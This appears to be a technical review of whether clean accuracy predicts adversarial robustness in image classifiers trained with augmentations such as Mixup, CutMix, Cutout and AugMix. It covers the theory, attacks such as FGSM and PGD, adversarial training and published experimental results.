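# Clean accuracy as a guide to adversarial robustness when models are trained with data augmentation

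## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and data augmentation

An image classifier is a model that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Developers usually choose between classifiers by clean accuracy, which is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. These test images come from the same distribution as the training images. A model with high clean accuracy can still fail on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make it mislabel them. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after an attacker alters them by a limited amount.

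Classifiers often score within half a percentage point of each other on a test set. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, trained one network design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the data augmentation, the random changes that a training procedure makes to its images. Test error was 3.10% with Cutout, 3.09% with Mixup and 2.88% with CutMix. The widest gap is 22 of the 10,000 test images, which hardly matters for ordinary use. But because of how clean and robust accuracy are defined, these figures can't show which classifier a company should deploy where people have reason to fool it, such as in a filter for pornographic images.

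### Misclassification risk and adversarial risk

Let X be a random test input, y its correct label and f the classifier. The misclassification risk is

R = P(f(X) ≠ y),

and clean accuracy is 1 − R. The adversarial risk for a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make, is

R_adv = P(some x′ within ε of X has f(x′) ≠ y),

and robust accuracy is 1 − R_adv. An attacker may also leave the input alone, so X itself is one of the permitted x′, and every input that the model already gets wrong counts towards both risks. R_adv can therefore never be below R.

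For two-class problems, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) expresses adversarial risk as the sum of misclassification risk, R, and boundary error. Boundary error is the probability that the model classifies an input X correctly but has a decision boundary, where its answer changes, within ε of X. A clean test set measures only R, so a model with R = 3% can have an adversarial risk anywhere from 3% to 100%.

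The same paper gives a small example in which the less accurate classifier is the more robust one. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε and labels them alternately negative and positive. A classifier that follows the strips exactly makes no errors on clean data, but its adversarial risk is 100% because every point is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean risk and an adversarial risk of 50%. The example is artificial in that moving a point by ε changes its true label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that benchmarks avoid this by using perturbations small enough that the true label should stay the same. The definitions therefore allow a less accurate model to be more robust, but whether real image classifiers come close to such a reversal has to be measured.

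Some papers report an attack success rate that counts only the inputs a model classified correctly before the attack. If two models both have 30% robust accuracy but clean accuracies of 97% and 80%, their attack success rates are 69% and 62.5%, so the model with higher clean accuracy looks less robust even though the two are equally accurate under attack. Robust accuracy is also an average, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure of 90% does not show how the model performs on the inputs that are easiest to attack.

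### Threat models and budgets

A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only for a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe the usual options in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A malware author, for example, cares only about making a malicious file pass as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries or learn a few facts about it. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, since designers cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret. Robust accuracy figures from different threat models are not comparable, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about robots and vehicles.

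Most work on images limits the attacker by the distance between the original image and the altered one. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single colour value. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. Croce and colleagues use this limit for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

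A budget of 0.5/255 is half of one level, and an ordinary image file cannot store such a change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that eight-bit images discard differences smaller than 1/255, and argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to them. To use this budget, an attacker would therefore have to alter the pixel values after the software has loaded them, not just upload a file. Experimenters use small budgets because models without any special defence fail so completely at larger ones that they cannot be told apart. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, chose 1/255 because it was just large enough to separate their models.

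The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so limiting it restricts the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change all of them by about 2.3 levels each, or change a single one by half its range. This budget is easy to confuse with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, but it allows an ℓ2 distance more than four times the largest possible under that ℓ∞ budget on such an image.

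Both distances are crude models of real attackers, who may rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but add that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises the opposite objection. It found that AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that serves as a common test standard, changes images so much at 8/255 that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. That helps only systems that run such a detector, and only until an attacker learns of the detector and starts evading it as well.

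### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. To find a harmful x′, an attacker usually holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input x to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. It keeps only the sign, plus or minus, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

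x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Small changes do so much damage because their effects add up across pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the FGSM step shifts the output by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels while the ℓ∞ budget stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

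For a deep network the gradient at x is only a local guide, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves a distance α along the sign of the gradient, projects the result back into the permitted region if it has left it, recomputes the gradient there and repeats:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

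where Π is the projection. Under ℓ∞, projecting means clipping each value to within ε of the original; ℓ2 versions follow the gradient itself and shrink a perturbation that has grown too long. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has kept its place: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

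Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training, the main defence, its usual form. The aim is to find weights that solve

min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack tried on it. By March 2021, the top model on the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues reached 66.56% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 92.23%, almost five points below that of the CutMix network of Yun and colleagues, which had no adversarial training.

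Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might find a harmful x′ where this one found none. Computing the exact value is infeasible for networks of useful size, and methods that prove a lower bound often give one far below the true value. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a test set, by contrast, gives an unbiased estimate of clean accuracy. They re-attacked PixelDefend, a published defence that had shown 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reduced its accuracy to below 10%. A common cause of such drops is gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist within the budget.

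This affects comparisons between models as well as single scores. If PGD works better on one model than on another, part of the measured gap comes from the attack and not from a difference in robustness. Changing the augmentation changes the loss surface that PGD searches, so comparisons between models trained with different augmentation may have this problem.

### Augmentation methods

Classical augmentation alters an image without changing its label. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), for example, used transformations that imitate what a camera might produce: horizontal flips, rotations of up to 2 degrees, random crops after padding the image by 4 pixels, and changes of up to 25% in brightness, contrast and saturation.

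Mixing augmentation combines two training examples and their labels. Mixup, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blends two whole images:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Training draws the weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. At α = 1 all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely; as α approaches 0, λ is nearly always close to 0 or 1 and the method turns back into ordinary training. The idea is to make the model's output change in a straight line between examples. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another:

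x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B,  ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B.

M is a mask of ones and zeros, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the rectangle covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image. If a patch from a cat picture covers 40% of a dog picture, the label becomes 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat.

Cutout only removes image content, blanking a randomly placed square, x̃ = M ⊙ x, and keeping the label. The original plan was to hide the features a network responded to most strongly, but *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) reports that random squares worked equally well.

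AugMix and PixMix keep the label too, despite their names. AugMix sends one image through several short chains of simple operations C₁, C₂, … (rotations, colour changes and so on), averages the results with random weights wᵢ, and blends the average with the original:

x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·Σ wᵢCᵢ(x).

It also adds a loss term that penalises the model for making different predictions on different versions of the same image. PixMix blends the training image with pictures of fractals and other structured patterns by adding or multiplying pixel values over several rounds.

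Noise-based augmentation adds random values to the input, x̃ = x + z, with z drawn from a normal distribution, for example. It takes less computation than adversarial training, but Goodfellow and colleagues found it a poor substitute. On handwritten digits, a network without a defence misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on random noise of the same maximum size gave an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. An attacker chooses the direction that changes the output, whereas random noise has no particular direction and on average barely changes it.

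Generated data comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model that has learned to produce new images of a given class. In *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class it as a way to enlarge the dataset before training starts, unlike methods such as Mixup, which work on each batch during training.

Each augmentation method also has an augmentation probability, the chance that training replaces a given example with an augmented version. At 0.5, about half the examples in each pass are augmented. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that most earlier studies had fixed this probability at one value, usually 0.5 or 1, and had applied the newer methods on top of flips and crops. Studies designed this way cannot separate the effect of Mixup from that of the flips, or show whether a lower probability would have had a different effect.

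Many of these methods are also known for "robustness" in another sense, corruption robustness, which is accuracy on images with blur, fog, snow or sensor noise, averaged over corruption types and severities. It differs from robust accuracy because nobody chooses the corruptions to make the model fail. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. A good score on corrupted images, which AugMix was designed to achieve, is no evidence of a good score under PGD.

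### The claim in three parts

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues reported that Mixup improves both clean accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* reported the opposite about resistance, and concluded that an augmentation can lower test error without lowering adversarial risk. The argument against choosing models by clean accuracy builds on findings like this, but it combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

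One claim is that models rank differently by clean accuracy than by robust accuracy. Anyone can check this by attacking a large pool of models in the same way.

Another claim is that augmentation causes the mismatch between clean and robust accuracy. Comparing published models cannot show this, because they also differ in architecture, training length and data. Establishing it requires experiments that change only the augmentation.

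The last claim is that choosing the model with the highest clean accuracy means getting one that performs worse under attack than another available candidate. Whether this is true depends on the candidates and the attack budget. If every candidate's accuracy drops to nearly zero at the relevant budget, clean accuracy ranks them badly, but this does no harm because no other choice would have been better. If some candidates were adversarially trained, selecting for clean accuracy will tend to exclude them, and this may have little to do with augmentation.

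## Theory: why equal test accuracy does not fix robustness

Test accuracy measures how often a classifier is right, but not which properties of an image the classifier relies on. Images usually have several properties that predict the label about equally well, and an attacker can change some much more easily than others. Augmentation can influence which ones a model learns to use.

### A worked example

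The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has mean y and standard deviation 0.5. Each of 10,000 weak features has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1, so on its own it predicts the label barely better than chance. All features are independent given the label.

Classifier A outputs the sign of the strong feature. That feature's mean lies two standard deviations from zero, so A is correct with probability Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Classifier B outputs the sign of the average of the weak features. Averaging 10,000 independent values leaves the mean at 0.02y but divides the standard deviation by 100, to 0.01, so B is also correct with probability Φ(0.02/0.01) = 97.7%.

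An attacker can now change every feature by up to ε = 0.04, an ℓ∞ budget. The best attack shifts each feature by the full 0.04 against the label. The strong feature's mean falls from 1 to 0.96, so A's accuracy is still Φ(0.96/0.5) = 97.3%. The weak features all shift in the same direction, so the mean of their average falls from 0.02 to −0.02, and B's accuracy drops to Φ(−2) = 2.3%.

Suppose training picks whichever of A and B is more accurate on augmented data. One augmentation sets the strong feature to zero in half of the examples, much as Cutout might blank the most informative part of an object. A is then no better than chance on those examples, so training picks B. Another augmentation, similar to a change in brightness, adds the same random amount to every weak feature in an example, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across examples. Averaging cannot remove a shift that all the features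 share, so the standard deviation of the average rises to √(0.01² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.022. This makes B less accurate than A, so training picks A.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.04 | Accuracy with strong feature erased half the time | Accuracy with shared random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strong feature) | 97.7% | 97.3% | 73.9% | 97.7% |
| B (average of weak features) | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 81.4% |

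Whichever augmentation the developer used, the clean test gives 97.7%. It cannot reveal which classifier training chose.

A is more robust than B only against some attackers. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can use all of it on the strong feature, which moves that feature's mean to zero and reduces A's accuracy to 50%. The same budget spread over B's 10,000 weak features changes each by only 0.01, and B's accuracy stays at Φ(1) = 84%.

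The forced choice between A and B also matters. The most accurate rule is a weighted sum of both kinds of feature, and it scores 99.8% on clean inputs but only 48% under the ℓ∞ attack. Erasing the strong feature would not change this rule, because a zero adds nothing to the sum. The shared shift would change it, because the best rule for shifted data gives each weak feature a fifth of its former weight. That rule scores 99.1% on clean inputs and 93% under attack, so it loses less than one point of clean accuracy and gains about 45 points of robust accuracy.

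*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* makes a related argument about any family of models too limited to classify every input correctly. If augmentation adds many examples around an input that the family's best classifier gets wrong, training may instead produce one that classifies those examples correctly but does worse overall, both on clean inputs and under attack.

### Robust and non-robust features

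Researchers call a feature robust if it still predicts the label after an attack within the budget. The strong feature in the example is robust under the ℓ∞ attack. The weak ones are non-robust because the attacker can reverse them, even though they predict the label on clean data. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, credit Ilyas and colleagues (2019) with showing that predictive but non-robust features make models too sensitive to small changes. On this account, training a model only for accuracy does not steer it away from such features, since they lower its test error.

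Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict in an artificial task of this kind, which Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, later adapted. The strong feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features has a mean of size 2/√d, and the attacker may change every feature by 4/√d. That is just enough to give an input of one class the weak features of the other, so only the strong feature still distinguishes them. Any particular input is then at most p/(1 − p) times as likely to be an attacked member of one class as a clean member of the other. A classifier that labels the attacked input correctly must label the identical clean input wrongly, so

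robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − clean accuracy).

If p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A model with 99% clean accuracy can then have at most 19% robust accuracy, because it can only exceed 95% clean accuracy by using the weak features. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 95%. The bound explains why the very highest clean accuracy may reduce robustness, but it allows two models with 95% clean accuracy to differ in robustness almost as much as A and B.

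### Rotation augmentation

Training on rotated images teaches a model to give the same answer whichever way up an object is. *Can we have it all?* extends the argument above to this case. Rotation rearranges the weak features, and the attacker's budget is large enough to make an input of one class resemble a rotated input of the other. The better a classifier recognises rotated inputs, the better this disguise works:

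robust accuracy ≤ 1 − (1 − p)/p × accuracy on rotated inputs.

With p = 0.6, a model that is 90% accurate on rotated inputs has at most 40% robust accuracy.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) derives a similar conflict from a simpler mechanism. If an attacker can shift an image by up to 3 pixels in each direction, the strong feature can end up in any of 49 positions. A model can tolerate such shifts by ignoring all 49 positions, but it then depends on the remaining weak features, which small pixel changes can reverse.

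Kamath and colleagues also tested real networks. As they widened the range of random rotations in training, small PGD attacks changed more of the networks' predictions, and test images lay closer on average to a decision boundary. But the networks also differed in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network trained without large rotations had 92.9% clean accuracy, and one trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees had 85.0%. Both had essentially no robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, so the difference in their robustness matters only at smaller budgets. Classical augmentation also uses much smaller rotations.

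Part of the conflict comes from the training schedule. With adversarial training at 8/255, adding rotations of up to 180 degrees reduced robust accuracy from 44.9% to 32.8% and clean accuracy from 80.1% to 54.6%. Kamath and colleagues then started from a network that had already learned rotations and increased both the rotation range and the attack budget in stages. This raised robust accuracy to 37.2%, clean accuracy to 66.6%, and accuracy on rotated images from 53.7% to 63.0%. Robust accuracy was still below the 44.9% reached without rotations.

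These results concern attackers who alter pixel values. For attackers who can only rotate or shift the image, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, under certain assumptions about the data.

### Excessive invariance

A model can also be too insensitive. If the budget is large enough to change what an image shows, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong, yet robust accuracy as usually calculated counts it as right. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Their automated method changed the label that people gave to 37 of 100 digits. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, people changed their label for 88% of them. One published model, mathematically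 proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at this budget, agreed with people on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-edited ones.

Clean accuracy did not reveal this either, because all six models in the main comparison scored 99% on unmodified digits. In a small set of examples with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the changes altered the labels people gave. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these examples, and a network adversarially trained for that budget agreed on none.

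Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to overly robust features, which predict the label in a particular dataset and remain predictive under large perturbations but do not determine what people see. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8. Augmentation can make such features less useful. Networks that also trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, although those trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

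The MNIST budgets are roughly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 fooled people on CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. The standard budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are well below these values, so excessive invariance is mainly a reason to distrust robust accuracy at unusually large budgets.

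### What the Mixup theorem covers

For Mixup, there is a mathematical argument that augmentation should improve robustness. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, begin by rewriting the Mixup loss. Averaged over all pairs, blending two examples and their labels is equivalent to keeping the label of example xᵢ and moving xᵢ a fraction 1 − λ of the way towards a random training example r. For small movements, the loss is then approximately

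L_mix ≈ L_std + R₁ + R₂ + R₃,

where L_std is the ordinary training loss. Write f for the model's score, p̂ᵢ for the probability it assigns to class 1, and yᵢ for the label, 0 or 1. For the logistic loss with two classes, the extra terms are averages over the training examples:

R₁ = E[1 − λ] · avg (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ E[r − xᵢ]

R₂ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] · avg p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) E[(∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ(r − xᵢ))²]

R₃ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] · avg (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ) E[(r − xᵢ)ᵀ ∇²f(xᵢ) (r − xᵢ)]

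The rewriting also changes the distribution of λ, so that E[1 − λ] = 1/3 for the common setting α = 1. R₁ and R₂ depend on the gradient of the score, and R₃ on its curvature. In networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, the score is piecewise linear, so R₃ vanishes.

An attacker exploits the same gradient. The approximate loss under a small attack contains one term proportional to the gradient's length and another proportional to its square. Mixup penalises the gradient only along certain directions, whereas the attacker follows the gradient's own direction. The angle between the gradient and the input links the two, and comparing them term by term shows that the approximate Mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss for an ℓ2 budget of ε_mix√d. Here d is the number of input values and

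ε_mix = R · c · E[1 − λ], with R = minᵢ |cos(∇f(xᵢ), xᵢ)|.

The constant c sets a lower limit on the size of the training inputs, ‖xᵢ‖₂ ≥ c√d. The result also holds for an ℓ∞ budget of ε_mix.

The proof assumes two classes, the logistic loss, centred inputs and a model that classifies every training example correctly. The model must be linear or a ReLU network without bias terms.

The budget depends on the trained model and may be very small. Because R is a minimum, a single training example whose gradient is nearly perpendicular to it can reduce the budget almost to zero. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a small network on 100 random points with ten features each, and R rose from 0.00002 to 0.061 during training. With α = 1 and features with a standard deviation of 1, the final value gives an ε_mix of at most about 0.02. R tends to grow after the model fits all its training data, so longer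 training may increase the budget. But *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes evidence that very long Mixup training worsens performance.

The bound is loose even within the budget. Because Mixup blends labels, its loss cannot fall below 0.25 with two equally common classes and α = 1. The adversarial loss is an average over the training examples, and each example that the attacker flips has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the approximations were exact, the lowest possible Mixup loss would still allow the attacker to succeed on up to 36% of the training examples.

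Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim robustness only against small attacks, typically single-step ones such as FGSM, and leave PGD to future work. This distinction does not matter for a linear model, where one step along the gradient is already the worst attack. In a deep network, however, PGD can reach regions where an approximation made at the original input no longer holds. The theorem is therefore compatible with *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*, which found that, of the augmentations it compared, Mixup had the highest adversarial risk under PGD.

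### Flat minima and coverage near the original image

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) offers a more general theory, although it excludes methods that mix labels. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the trained weights change slightly. Yoo and Yoon argue that a small change to an input has about the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights. If augmentation covers the neighbourhood of each training image, training keeps the loss low there and therefore also for nearby weights. The resulting flatness tightens an upper bound on the error under a different data distribution.

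The condition is that, for each image, the augmentation gives a positive probability density to every possible image within some radius γ > 0. Taken literally, this is demanding, and rotation fails it because rotating an image produces only a single curve of possible results and leaves nearly all of the neighbourhood empty. Random noise drawn evenly from a small range fills the neighbourhood, but it barely helped against FGSM in the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. The upper bound also includes a term for the difference between the training and test distributions, which can be as large as 1. At that value the bound permits an error rate of 100%, so it may be of little use for inputs that an attacker has chosen.

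Yoo and Yoon checked the condition indirectly by measuring how many augmented images lay close to their originals. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix images were within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. The share was 3.8% for RandAugment, which applies a varying selection of standard operations, and 0.12% for PixMix. It was almost zero for DeepAugment and StyleAug, which use neural networks to restyle images.

Only some of their robustness tests involve an attacker. These use PGD with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet, with between 2 and 20 steps. The tests whose names end in "-C", such as CIFAR-10-C, measure corruption robustness instead. Two further tests, PACS and OfficeHome, measure accuracy on images in unfamiliar styles. The CIFAR-10 results, with errors converted to accuracies, were:

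| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Corruptions (CIFAR-10-C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.3% | 22.3% | 1.5% | 69.5% |
| AugMix | 95.6% | 29.3% | 0.4% | 84.8% |
| RandAugment | 95.8% | 23.7% | 0.1% | 80.4% |
| PixMix | 95.8% | 34.8% | 0.5% | 89.4% |
| DeepAugment | 80.9% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| StyleAug | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 69.5% |

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix differ by at most 0.2 points in clean accuracy, but their robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack ranges from 23.7% to 34.8%. Under the ℓ∞ attack all three fail almost completely, so the choice between them would make no practical difference.

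The results only partly fit the theory. The three augmentations that generate some images near the originals produced flatter minima on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and improved robustness to corruptions and ℓ2 attacks. But models trained with PixMix were the most robust of the three to ℓ2 attacks on both datasets, even though PixMix generates far fewer nearby images than AugMix. On the smaller version of ImageNet, all three augmentations raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under the ℓ2 attack. In another experiment, adding AugMix to FGSM adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 minimum flatter by every measure, yet robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 fell from 5.5% to 1.6%.

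Yoo and Yoon found only a weak correlation between clean accuracy and robustness, with examples of all four combinations of the two rising and falling. Three of the four also appear in the PGD results alone. PixMix improved both clean accuracy and ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10, StyleAug slightly raised clean accuracy there but sharply lowered ℓ2 robustness, and StyleAug lowered both on CIFAR-100. Their example of the fourth, lower clean accuracy with better robustness, is PixMix on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points and error on corrupted images fell by 7.9 points, but error under attack fell by only 0.7 points for ℓ2 and less than 0.1 for ℓ∞. Because the gains under attack are so small and each ImageNet figure comes from a single training run, this example is very weak evidence about attacks, though it is good evidence about corruptions.

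## Experiments that vary augmentation in standard training

Some experiments change only the augmentation and then attack the resulting models. The first well-known one favoured Mixup. Later ones mostly did not, partly because they used stronger attacks and partly because they tested Mixup separately from the flips and crops that usually accompany it.

### The 2017 Mixup test

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues attacked three ImageNet models, two with ordinary training and one with Mixup. All three were ResNet-101 networks, members of a widely used family of convolutional networks in which the number gives the count of layers. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels. In the black-box tests, the researchers computed the altered images on one ordinary model and then showed them to the other two. The errors in the paper convert to these accuracies:

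| Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| White-box, ten steps | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Black-box FGSM | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Black-box, ten steps | 42.7% | 59.1% |

The paper described the Mixup model as 2.7 times as robust under white-box FGSM and 1.25 times as robust under black-box FGSM. These are ratios of the accuracy that remained after the attack, and they are uninformative when hardly any accuracy remains. By the same calculation, Mixup would be four times as robust under the ten-step attack, even though it misclassified 99.6% of the images. Its top-5 accuracy under that attack was 4.2%, lower than the 6.6% for ordinary training. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues acknowledged that neither model withstood the attack.

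The black-box comparison probably overstates Mixup's robustness too. Images altered to fool one model tend to fool similar models, and the ordinary target was trained the same way as the model used to create the images, while the Mixup target was not.

### One augmentation at a time

All the 2017 models also used classical augmentation, whereas *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) tested each method alone. It trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) with classical augmentation, with Mixup at α = 1, or with images from one of two GANs. The augmentation probability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with three random seeds for each setting. Each GAN was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set and supplied 200 new images for every original.

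Classical augmentation gave the lowest clean error, 5.39% when applied with probability 0.8. Mixup reduced clean error by less, and GAN images hardly changed it. Mixup models had the highest risk under all four PGD attacks, which used ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 with 10 or 100 steps, and using Mixup more often raised that risk. Models trained on GAN images had a much lower risk. A GAN model and a Mixup model could therefore both match or beat the unaugmented network on clean images and still differ in robustness. Mixup models were also the least robust under ℓ∞ attacks with budgets of 0.03 (close to 8/255), 0.05 and 0.1.

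The gaps narrowed as the attacks became stronger, for two reasons. A larger budget pushes all models towards complete failure. More steps within the same budget only improve the search, so any part of a gap that disappears between 10 and 100 steps was a measurement error. The 10-step results, where the gaps were widest, therefore overstate the differences. With 10 steps, classical augmentation also appeared no riskier at high probabilities, but with 100 steps its ℓ2 risk rose with the probability.

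The same paper used influence scores to study why augmentation has so much effect on the finished model. These scores estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image were given more weight. Augmented images had a wider range of scores than originals for every method. An original image appears unchanged many times during training, so the network fits it closely and soon learns little more from it, while random augmentation gives the network a new version of the image each time.

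### With and without classical augmentation

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues extended the experiment in 2024 to five methods and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, Manifold Mixup and, on CIFAR-10 only, images from a diffusion model. Manifold Mixup blends a network's internal representations of two images as well as their labels. They trained ResNet-18 networks with each method at ten probabilities from 0.1 to 1 and averaged the results over three runs. They then repeated the experiment with classical augmentation added at a probability of 0.5. The main attacks were 100-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 or an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

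The paper summarises the results relative to a network with no augmentation at all:

| Method | Accuracy, alone | Robustness, alone | Accuracy, with classical | Robustness, with classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical only | – | – | much higher | much higher |
| Mixup | slightly lower | much lower | much higher | slightly higher |
| Manifold Mixup | much higher | much lower | much higher | slightly higher |
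| CutMix | much higher | much lower | much higher | slightly higher |
| Cutout | slightly higher | slightly lower | much higher | much higher |
| Diffusion images | much lower | unchanged | slightly higher | slightly higher |

CutMix and Manifold Mixup are the clearest cases of augmentation raising clean accuracy while lowering robustness. Under the ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10, the models' error rates ranged from about 50% to about 90%.

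The paper contradicts itself about how diffusion images affect clean accuracy. One passage reports that using more of them significantly increases it, but another passage and two summary tables report a strong fall. A fall also fits the combined experiment better. When diffusion images replaced all the originals and classical augmentation was added, the network was only about as accurate as one trained with no augmentation, although it was more robust.

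Mixup's effect on clean accuracy also varies. Without classical augmentation, it raised accuracy with ResNet-50 in 2020 and slightly lowered it with ResNet-18 in 2024. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues had found that mixup, combined with flips and crops, cut the CIFAR-10 error of a similar 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2%.

Robustness fell further as Mixup, CutMix or Manifold Mixup was applied with higher probability, which strengthens the case that augmentation is the cause. With CutMix alone, raising the probability improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness, so a developer who tuned this setting on clean images would move towards a more vulnerable model. Adding classical augmentation weakened the effect, and the probability of Cutout hardly mattered with or without it.

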